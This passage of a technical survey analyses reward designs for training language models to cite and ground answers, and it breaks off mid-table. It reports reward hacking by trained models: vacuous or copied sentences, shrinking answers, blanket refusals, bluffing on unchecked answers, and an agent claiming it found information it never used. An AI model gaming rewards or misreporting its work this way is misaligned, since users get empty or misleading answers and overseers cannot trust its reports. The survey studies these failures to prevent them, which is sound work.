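| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

Plain GRPO reached a reward of 98.9, close to the maximum, but its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and exact match fell by 18 points. After training, 81.0% of answers contained no authored sentence, up from 15.4%. Copying alone can't explain the reward, since copying every sentence at the original rates would give about 95.8. Shorter answers probably account for the rest, because R is an average and dropping all but the safest sentence doesn't lower it.

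Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. Its answers shrank to fewer than eight words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward was 99.8, but exact match was 0.5. The copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a designer who tracked only copying would have considered the run a success.

#### Two penalties that moved the problem

A KL penalty charges the policy for drifting from the model it started from. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers y. Here π(y) is the policy's probability of writing y, and π_ref(y) is the starting model's. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. In theory, the best policy is

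π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. If β is 0.04, the value in this experiment, the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 12 times as often as the other. If β is 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.3. A larger β weakens the preference for high-scoring answers equally, whether they are copied or well grounded. In the experiment, the penalty kept copying at its original level, while refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier.

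The copy penalty reduces R by λ times the answer's copy share. Pham and colleagues set λ to 0.071, the gap between s_c and s_a on this model's training questions, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. The model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Its average support score was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals. A sentence such as "the passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing and passes the check, so it is the safest thing to write. Most of the vacuous sentences in this row are probably refusals too.

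DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on fixed pairs of answers and makes the better-scoring one more likely. It also increased copying. Even when Pham and colleagues used only pairs in which both answers had nearly the same share of copying, copying rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Of the sentences it would have reinforced or discouraged in samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of the grounded ones (authored, supported and not vacuous) and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. It would therefore have reinforced copied sentences almost as often as grounded ones.

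### Authored-sentence credit

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, authored-sentence credit, changes both the reward and the advantage. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copying:** less than half of its words lie in verbatim matches with the passages.
- **Vacuity:** the checker does not accept it when given only the question.
- **Support:** the checker's probability p that the passages support it is above 0.5.

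A sentence that fails any test gets a credit of 0, and one that passes them all gets 1 + log₂ p, which is 0.68 at p = 0.8, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1.

The program then pools the sentences from all the answers to a question. To compute a sentence's advantage, it subtracts the pool's mean credit from the sentence's credit and divides the result by the pool's standard deviation. It gives this advantage to every token in the sentence. The only extra check is one question-only call for each authored sentence.

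Suppose a group has two answers, A and B, with three sentences each. The checker accepts all three sentences in A, so R is 1, and two of the three in B, so R is 0.667.

| Sentence | Kind | p | Credit | GRPO advantage | Sentence advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Grounded | 0.90 | 0.848 | +1.00 | +1.06 |
| A2 | Copied | 0.99 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.98 |
| A3 | Vacuous | 0.97 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.98 |
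| B1 | Grounded | 0.95 | 0.926 | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| B2 | Grounded | 0.80 | 0.678 | −1.00 | +0.65 |
| B3 | Unsupported | 0.20 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.98 |

The mean credit is 0.409, with a standard deviation of 0.415. GRPO with R reinforces the copied and vacuous sentences in A and discourages the two grounded sentences in B. Sentence advantages reverse all four errors.

Sentence advantages also remove the reward for dropping a doubtful sentence. Under R, deleting B3 raises B's score to 1. With sentence advantages, deleting B3 raises the pool's mean, which lowers the advantage of B1 to +1.07 and of B2 to +0.46.

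Training reinforces only sentences with above-average credit, so it can penalize a well-supported sentence. If the pool held only the three grounded sentences, B2 would get −1.35. Training therefore favors statements that the checker scores as supported with very high confidence, which may not be the ones a reader most needs.

A designer could adapt the method to citations by running the support test against only the passages that a sentence cites. Adding the vacuity test would also withhold reward from some filler that earns full marks under the *DR Tulu* formula. Pham and colleagues tested neither change.

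#### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained four models and tested them on ASQA, RAGTruth and three datasets not used in training (ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA). The table gives averages over all five. An LLM judge not used in training estimated the error rate, which is the share of authored sentences without support. A second checker, also not used in training, counted the supported authored sentences per answer.

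| Model | Error rate, before | Error rate, after | Supported sentences, before | Supported sentences, after | Refusals, before | Refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 5.4% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 10.9% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.3% | 2.5% |

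The error rate fell in all 20 combinations of model and collection, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46%. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals became rarer in every combination.

Other rewards sometimes reached lower error rates than authored-sentence credit. GRPO with a KL penalty lowered Qwen3.5-4B's error rate to 3.1%, but the trained model declined 43.9% of the questions. A sentence-level reward without the copying and vacuity tests had slightly lower error rates on both Llama models, but it increased copying in all 20 combinations. The case for authored-sentence credit therefore depends on how much supported text the model still writes. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no other reward had both a lower error rate and at least as many supported authored sentences.

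Human ratings confirm the improvement but suggest that it is smaller than the judge estimated. Two annotators labelled sentences from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 ELI5 questions without knowing which model wrote them. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a drop of about a quarter. The judge's estimates for the same model on ELI5 fell by more than a third, from 27.9% to 17.4%.

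The annotators also compared whole answers in 75 pairs. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. Two LLM judges rated the models about equal. Together, these results are good evidence that training did not lower answer quality, but only weak evidence that it improved it.

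#### Which parts mattered

Pham and colleagues changed one part at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. The first three columns are averages over the five collections.

| Version | Copy share | Vacuous | Supported sentences | Error rate, ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.1 | 27.9 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Full method | 22.2 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| No copying test | 33.3 | 11.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| No vacuity test | 21.3 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
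| One advantage per answer | 25.1 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Credit of 0 or 1 | 20.9 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Removing the copying test brought copying back above its original level. Removing the vacuity test doubled the error rate on ExpertQA but lowered it slightly on RAGTruth and ClapNQ. The graded credit mattered least. It lowered the error rate by 0.3 to 0.7 points, which is no larger than some of the differences between two runs of the full method with different seeds.

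#### What the tests miss

The copying test checks only for matching words, so a policy can pass it by changing a word or two in every stretch of five. The trained models did not learn to do this. They wrote fewer close paraphrases than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 combinations. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to do so.

The method also discourages correct refusals. A refusal gets no credit if the checker rejects it or accepts it given the question alone, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly declined. In 181 comparisons between such an answer and the refusal, the judge usually preferred the refusal, and the trained models' win rate was 32.3%. A designer who expects unanswerable questions needs a separate reward for declining them.

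### When the reader wants the source's own words

Copying is a fault only if the reader wanted something else. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to copy on purpose. They have medicine in mind, where a patient, or a doctor facing a rare disease, may not be able to tell whether a paraphrase is accurate. A verbatim passage avoids paraphrasing errors, and the reader can find it by searching the source.

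Copy coverage is the share of an answer's words that lie in copied fragments, and copy density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the length of the answer. A 20-word answer with copied fragments of 10 and 5 words has a coverage of 0.75 and a density of 6.25. With three fragments of 5 words, coverage is the same but density falls to 3.75, so density can be used to tell long quotations from scattered phrases.

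Long and colleagues made training data by prompting a model to answer in three ways: reordering sentences from the source, joining them with short linking phrases, and revising a draft until it copied enough of the source. They filtered the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, then used DPO to make the model more likely to produce them than ordinary answers. The training set had 365 questions.

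On FaithEval, a test in which passages contradict common knowledge, the three trained models answered 89.3% to 92.8% of questions correctly, 12.2 to 24.5 points above the best rival method. The gain shows that the training method as a whole works, but copying may account for only part of it. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, although none of these was in the test. The answers preferred in training also ended with the correct conclusion, while many of the rejected ones ended with a wrong one.

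Both papers find that copied text contains fewer errors, but they differ on what the answer is for. If readers need quotations, a designer can require quotation marks and check each quotation by string matching, which is more reliable than an entailment checker. The copying test can then apply to the text outside the quotation marks, where the model should explain the sources in its own words.

### Accurate answers that miss the question

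A reward for precision alone pays for the share of claims that are true, so it leaves out how much the answer covers and whether it answers the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers from memory. Their program splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. With F supported claims out of T, the reward is

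F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

or −1 if the format is wrong. The first part measures precision, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. They varied λ and μ and averaged the results over six collections of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, which played no part in training, preferred the answer to the starting model's.

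| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

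The precision reward made answers more accurate but less useful. Adding detail raised accuracy and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model added true but general statements. In an early experiment, a model that knew little about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Such a list would receive a citation reward if each fact had a good source.

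Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that precision rewards make answers shorter and less detailed, but in their GRPO results the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 with the precision reward alone. The "+ 1" in the formula may be one reason, because it gives very short answers a lower score. A single correct claim scores only 0.5, ten out of ten score 0.91 and thirty out of thirty score 0.97. The number of supported claims did fall, to 17.5, when they trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers.

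Adding the relevance reward restored the win rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points. This result depends on the judge because no person checked the answers, and the judge used in training was the starting model itself.

### What an honest refusal should earn

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer a reward of +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. The usual two-valued reward gives −1 to anything except a correct answer, so in a group of one refusal and one wrong answer, both get an advantage of zero. With the three-valued reward, the refusal gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

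Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns a. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than declining earns when p exceeds (1 + a)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different values of a on CRAG, a collection of factual questions with retrieved documents. The two-valued reward corresponds to a = −1, where declining earns the same as a wrong answer.

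| Reward for declining, a | Answering pays if p exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the reward for declining rises, the model gives fewer wrong answers and also fewer correct ones. Raising it from −1 to 0 lowers wrong answers by 20 points and correct ones by 4. Raising it further to +0.5 lowers wrong answers by another 4 points but correct ones by another 6.

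Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining to answer. Their measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, also counts declining as 0, so it favours a model trained with that reward. If declining is worth half as much as a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The reward for declining should therefore reflect how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer for the model's users.

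Across four question sets, three of which were not used in training, the three-valued reward lowered the average share of wrong answers to 18.8%, from 47.7% with the two-valued reward. The average share of correct answers also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%, a larger drop than on CRAG alone.

A refusal scores 0, so its advantage is negative only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The paper instead describes refusals as penalised in any group that contains a correct answer. But in a group with one correct answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, the refusal's advantage is +0.30. Designers usually want this, since declining a question is better than answering it when the model gets it wrong more often than right.

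### One contradiction and the reward is zero

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer earns 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The method collects up to ten web pages for each question before training. During training, it picks the eight most relevant excerpts, and the verifier, a 32-billion-parameter model, compares them with the whole answer in one pass.

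At first sight, this reward should make answers shorter, for the same reason that an all-or-nothing existence check favours short citation lists. It also gives "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer, because neither contradicts anything.

The KL penalty limits both effects. Every error-free answer, including declining, earns the same reward, so the best policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, declines 5% of the time and is wrong 65% of the time. Once training has removed the wrong answers, the model is correct 86% of the time and declines 14% of the time. If it starts out correct only 1% of the time and declines 5% of the time, it ends up declining 83% of the time. Training therefore makes the model decline mainly on questions it rarely answered correctly before, without an explicit reward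 for doing so.

The method protects less well against shorter answers. Suppose each claim is correct 95% of the time, and the starting model is equally likely to write an answer with two claims or one with twenty. Most of the long answers contain an error, so removing the faulty answers raises the share of short ones from 50% to 72%. The revised version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) includes a proof that the method preserves the distribution of error-free answers, but answers can still get shorter on average because error-free answers tend to be short.

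In practice, answers became only slightly shorter. On Qwen3-8B, the method reduced the share of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%. They fell by 22.8% for a model trained on the share of supported claims, which had learned to make fewer or more generic claims.

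Some of this stability came from the training procedure, because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The reward penalises only contradictions, so an unsupported claim isn't penalised if the documents don't mention its subject. A citation reward has to be stricter, because readers expect the cited source to confirm the claim.

### When a safe statement pays more than an honest attempt

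Rewarding statements that the checker cannot test can also teach a model to bluff. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) examines when this happens. In one experiment, a model reads a short program and decides whether it has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, which the checker can test. If it answers "correct", it earns its reward without a test, even when the program has a bug.

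Let b be the reward for the untested answer, r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy program, bluffing earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns p × r on average. Suppose k of the n rollouts in a group bluff. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, the expected advantage of a bluff is

((n − k)/n) × (b − p × r)

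The honest answer therefore becomes more common if pr/b is above 1. One of the models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so the reward for a counterexample would have to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for the untested answer.

The same rule covers refusals. If a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ, adding λ to every reward gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The rule then predicts that the model will keep answering if λ is below p/(1 − p). With λ = 1, p must be above 0.5, which is the threshold in *TruthRL*. For a model that solved 70.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, the predicted limit on λ is about 2.3. In the experiment, a run with λ near 3 kept answering, while two runs with λ near 9 ended up declining almost everything.

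Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, covering logic problems, two code models and mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in bluffing or constant refusal. Some runs slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at honest attempts during training. On the logic problems, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87.

A test of this explanation replaced the checker with random rewards for honest attempts, set to the same average at the start. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker stayed honest and two ended between honesty and collapse, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. A checker can therefore keep a model honest by improving its skill, even if the rewards initially favour bluffing.

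Two further effects complicate the rule. Training also includes correct programs, and learning to call these correct makes the model more likely to call buggy ones correct too. With pr/b at 1.25, both code models therefore reported almost no bugs early in training and only later began to recover. Setting the reward for the honest answer too high causes the opposite error. With pr/b at 3, the two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 steps, compared with 80% and 74% before training.

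Training first with a generous reward can make a stricter one safe later. On the harder logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a model only for answers with a valid proof or its equivalent. This raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a stricter reward, for which pr/b was 0.92 with the original model and 1.07 with the improved one. The improved model gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time with all three seeds. The original model, trained on the stricter reward from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

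In a citation reward, the safe statement may be a refusal or a sentence that needs no source. The *DR Tulu* formula gives the latter the same reward as a fully supported claim. If full support counts as success, r equals b, so pr/b equals p, which is below 1 whenever some cited claims fail. The rule then predicts that the model will drift towards uncited filler unless another part of the reward favours content. Nobody has tested that prediction, and the experiments behind the rule used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, often with a single seed.

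## Checking that the model used the source it cites

A support check compares a claim with the cited passage, so it doesn't show whether the model took the claim from that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, receives a document stating that it is Berlin, and answers "Berlin [1]". The model may have used document 1, or it may have answered from memory and then looked for a document that agreed. The text is the same either way, so every check on the final text gives it the same score.

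A citation added from memory can pass the existence and support checks, but it isn't faithful, because the document didn't influence the statement. To test for this influence, a program has to change the document and observe what the model does.

Estimates of the problem vary widely. In the paper's version of the word-copying test, the citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan later used the test and found this in about one in seven cases. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one counted only new answers that repeated the original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all new answers.

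### When support is enough

If a reader checks the cited passage and it confirms the claim, it matters little how the model arrived at the claim. Whether the model used the source matters more when readers rarely check, when the documents are hard to interpret, as in law and medicine, or when the documents may change. For example, if a hospital replaces a treatment guideline, a model that reads the guideline will change its advice, but one that answers from memory may repeat the old advice and cite whatever source looks closest.

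Rewarding only final answers can make a model more willing to answer without evidence. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested this with Search-R1, a method that rewards search agents for correct final answers. On questions whose evidence the experimenters had deleted, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of the time before training and 3% to 14% within 100 training steps. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), tool-using agents acted less often when one decisive record was unavailable, but still acted about half the time.

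Checking whether citations support their claims reveals some of the damage. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical search agent to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. They then withheld the accuracy reward unless every claim cited a document that entailed it, and also rewarded support, relevant searches and fewer searches. With this reward, the share fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%.

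A support gate is a sensible first step and may be all a designer needs. But it still passes a claim that the model recalled from memory and then matched to a good source.

### SelfCite: removing the cited sentences

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by its effect on the model's own probabilities. Let r be a statement in the answer, C the full context and E the sentences that r cites. The score has two parts:

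drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to produce the statement. The hold is close to zero or positive if those sentences are enough by themselves. When the two are added, the full-context terms cancel:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The table applies this to a statement with a probability of 0.40 given the full context. The other probabilities are invented for illustration, and the logarithms are natural.

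| Case | p, cited sentences only | p, cited sentences removed | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one source has the fact, and the model cites it | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.29 | 2.71 |
| The model cites an irrelevant sentence | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Two sources have the fact, and the model cites one | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.29 | −0.15 |
| Two sources have the fact, and the model cites both | 0.38 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.05 | 2.94 |
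| The model already knows the fact and cites the right source | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.24 |

In the third row, the two sources give the same information, so removing the cited one changes little even if the model relied on it. The reward is much higher for citing both, although one would be enough for a reader.

The last row matters if a designer uses this reward in GRPO. Rollouts in a group usually make different statements, so statements to which the model assigns a low probability without the documents would get a higher reward than well-known facts with equally good citations. Chuang and colleagues avoid this by comparing only different citations for the same statement.

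#### Training and results

The starting model had already learned to cite individual sentences. For each statement in an answer, Chuang and colleagues sampled ten citation strings, about five of them distinct, and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on preference pairs of original and improved answers, using SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model. The two answers in each pair differed only in their citations, so the model could learn only from those. Training used 2,000 questions and no labelled citations.

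In one case, the correct set of three sentences got a reward of 0.578. A set that missed one of them and included a wrong one got 0.547, and two worse sets got 0.461 and 0.375. The ranking was right, but the gap between the best two was small, at 0.031.

On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training. It reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten citations at test time. For these scores, GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supports each statement. Answer correctness hardly changed. The F1 results show that rewarding a model for using its sources can improve how well its citations support its statements, but they don't measure how much more the model relied on those sources.

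The chosen citations were slightly longer than the original, rejected ones, so the model could also learn to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. The table shows the effect on HotpotQA.

| Training | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| With length balancing | 71.5 | 105.7 |
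| Without length balancing | 60.5 | 152.9 |

Balancing only partly solved the problem. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4.

#### The same idea inside GRPO

*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to whole answers. It removes one labelled supporting document at a time and finds which removal lowers the answer's log-probability most. The reward is the size of that drop divided by the square root of the answer's length, or zero if the drop is below a threshold. Without the division, the model quickly learned to write long, repetitive answers that reached the token limit.

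PRGB uses placeholders to stop models from answering from memory. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PRGB was 86.7% after training with the reward for correct answers, 88.1% with the new reward and 89.4% with the product of the two rewards. With reasoning switched off, accuracy with the new reward alone was 76.6%, no better than with the reward for correct answers.

The policy generates its own wording here, so it can also raise the reward by writing text that is improbable without the document. Tan and colleagues found that document numbers and specific details from the documents consistently received high scores. Long verbatim quotations should score well for the same reason, so this reward may encourage copying. The reward can also penalise a correct answer from memory when the document is wrong.

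These tests need extra computation. SelfCite runs the model twice for each distinct candidate citation, which comes to about ten runs per statement. The runs with only the cited sentences are short. CTRL-RAG needs a separate run for each supporting document it removes.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, base a reward on how much the latest search results change the probability of the model's next reasoning step and query. To measure this, they hide the results from the model's attention instead of deleting them, which keeps the length and position of the text from affecting the comparison. A misleading document can change the next step as much as a useful one, so they combine this reward with one for a correct answer.

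### Proof-of-Use: changing the evidence during a run

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that can search the web, read web pages, and query a knowledge graph or a local collection. It addresses tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by calling tools and answering correctly even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

Ma and colleagues document two kinds of failure in DeepResearcher, an agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers. When they retrained it with more tools, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the page reader. This shows poor use of the tools, but not that the agent ignored what it retrieved. In another test, they replaced a tool's output with the single word "content", and the agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on. This is more direct evidence that the agent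 ignored what it retrieved, but they give one example and no failure rate.

#### The reward parts

Each retrieved item has an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful, yes or no, and cite the items it found useful before it continues. The reward has three parts:

- **Citation:** a step earns +1 if its tags are valid, its verdict matches its citations (some for yes, none for no) and every cited identifier exists. Otherwise it earns −1. The program averages these scores over the steps that follow a tool call.
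- **Sensitivity to evidence:** the program picks one valid step at random and changes the evidence. If the verdict was yes, it replaces the cited text with off-topic text and pays the fall in the probability of "yes". If the verdict was no, it replaces one result with relevant-looking text from a language model and pays the rise in that probability.
- **Answer:** the program mixes a score for how well the cited evidence supports the answer with a score for correctness. The weight shifts towards correctness as the agent's answers improve.

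The total is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. Suppose the model's probability for "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after the swap, so the sensitivity part is 0.7. If all the citations are valid, the total is 0.9 for a correct, fully supported answer and still 0.57 for a wrong, unsupported one. A correct answer without any search earns at most 0.33, assuming the sensitivity part is zero when there is nothing to test. The reward therefore strongly encourages searching, even on questions the model could answer correctly from memory.

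#### Results and weak points

The table gives the percentage of answers that an LLM judge marked correct, averaged over seven question sets. All three agents had the same tools.

| Agent | Average |
|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, retrained | 60.2 |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 41.9 |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 67.4 |

Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, from 38.9 to 31.8. The Proof-of-Use agent's score fell only from 45.6 to 43.9.

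These gains come from the whole method, which also includes imitation of GPT-5's runs and a reward for supported answers. The best evidence for the perturbation itself is that testing two steps per run instead of one made training more stable and improved final performance. Perturbing one step takes fairly little computation because the program can reuse the computation for the text before the change. The program also needs replacement text, which in the "no" case requires a language model.

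The perturbation's main weakness is that it tests the agent's verdict, not its answer. An agent could learn to say "no" to off-topic text and "yes" to relevant text, then ignore the text and answer from memory. The invented text also doesn't have to be true, so the reward may teach the agent to trust anything that looks relevant. A stricter test would keep the topic but change the fact that answers the question, then check whether the answer changes. If several sources contain the fact, the program would have to change it in all of them.

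*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a related failure in models that read images and text. Rewarding consistency between reasoning and answers on altered inputs favoured easy strategies, such as following captions that happened to be correct. The models did not learn to tell valid from invalid reasoning.

Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising the policy whenever a citation moves in their word-copying test, but they haven't trained a model with this penalty. The copied words always come at the end of a passage, so a policy could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the ends of passages. Placing the words at random positions would prevent this.

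### VERITAS: comparing each step with the next

VERITAS, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Correctness*, leaves the evidence unchanged. It checks whether consecutive parts of an agent's run are consistent, using three measures:

- **Think-search:** does the search query follow from the reasoning before it?
- **Information-think:** does the reasoning after a search use the retrieved text correctly?
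- **Think-answer:** does the final reasoning step support the answer?

The table gives their results for existing agents on HotpotQA. An LLM judge scored the first two measures. The third is the share of answers whose text appears in the preceding reasoning.

| Agent | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
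| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA-7B | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

The agents had similar accuracy but very different consistency scores. Adding a format reward to Search-R1 left accuracy almost unchanged, but the information-think score fell by more than half. That agent often searched again without discussing the results, and answered only when it ran out of searches. Xu and colleagues describe think-search consistency as high for all the agents, but DeSA-7B scored only 0.256 on that measure. The comparison doesn't include the models before training, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency came from rewarding answers.

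For training, Xu and colleagues add 0.05 times the information-think score and 0.02 times the think-answer score to a reward of 1 for an exact match. They leave out think-search because Search-R1 already does well on it. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements assigns the information-think score. The model's judgements matched one author's labels on 91 of 100 examples.

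The next table shows the effect of adding only the information-think reward to Search-R1's training, averaged over seven question sets. In the last row, the reward was off for the first pass through the data and then increased gradually.

| Training | Exact match | Information-think |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Information-think reward from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |
| Information-think reward added later | 0.447 | 0.697 |

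Xu and colleagues interpret the middle row as reward hacking, because the model became more consistent but less accurate than with the delayed reward. Its accuracy was still no lower than with the answer reward alone, so the early reward may just have left the model less room to explore better searches. A designer who values a readable record of the reasoning might prefer the middle version.

The gains in consistency are less certain than the gains in accuracy because the same model scored information-think during training and in these tests. Xu and colleagues used a separate judge for their survey of existing agents, but not here. Three runs of the delayed version had exact-match scores of 0.442 to 0.446, all above the baseline.

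Like C-GRPO's evidence chains, VERITAS compares pieces of text, so it can't establish that one caused another. An agent that can answer without the search results can also summarize them fairly and repeat its answer in its reasoning, which would satisfy both rewarded measures. Occasionally changing the evidence while using VERITAS would show whether the agent's answer follows the documents as closely as its written reasoning does.

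## Testing the reward before and during training

A designer can find many of the exploits described so far by scoring a few bad answers before training, when the reward is still easy to fix. The next steps are to measure the checker's errors, log the right quantities during training, and evaluate the trained model with checkers and people that were not involved in the reward.

### Scoring bad answers written by hand

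Suppose a prompt supplies passages [1] to [5], and the gold ones are [2] and [4]. An honest but imperfect answer has five factual sentences. Three cite a gold passage that supports them. The fourth states a fact from [4] but cites [1], and the fifth cites [2] but goes beyond all the passages. The designer then writes six bad answers:

- **No citations:** the same five sentences without markers
- **Every source cited:** the same sentences, each citing all five passages
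- **Copied passages:** five sentences copied from [2] and [4], with the right markers
- **Trivial sentences:** one supported sentence that cites [2], and four uncited ones such as "The bridge was built"
- **Irrelevant sources:** the same sentences as the honest answer, citing only [1], [3] and [5], which don't support them
- **Broken tag:** the honest answer with its fourth citation corrected but a closing tag missing.

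The table shows their scores on the gated reward from the four-rollout example, the average per-claim F1 from *DR Tulu* (without the part for valid identifiers), and the share of sentences that the supplied passages support. Scores higher than the honest answer's are in bold.

| Answer | Gated reward | Per-claim support F1 | Share of supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, imperfect | 2.30 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
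| No citations | 1.50 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Every source cited | 2.07 | **0.8** | 0.8 |
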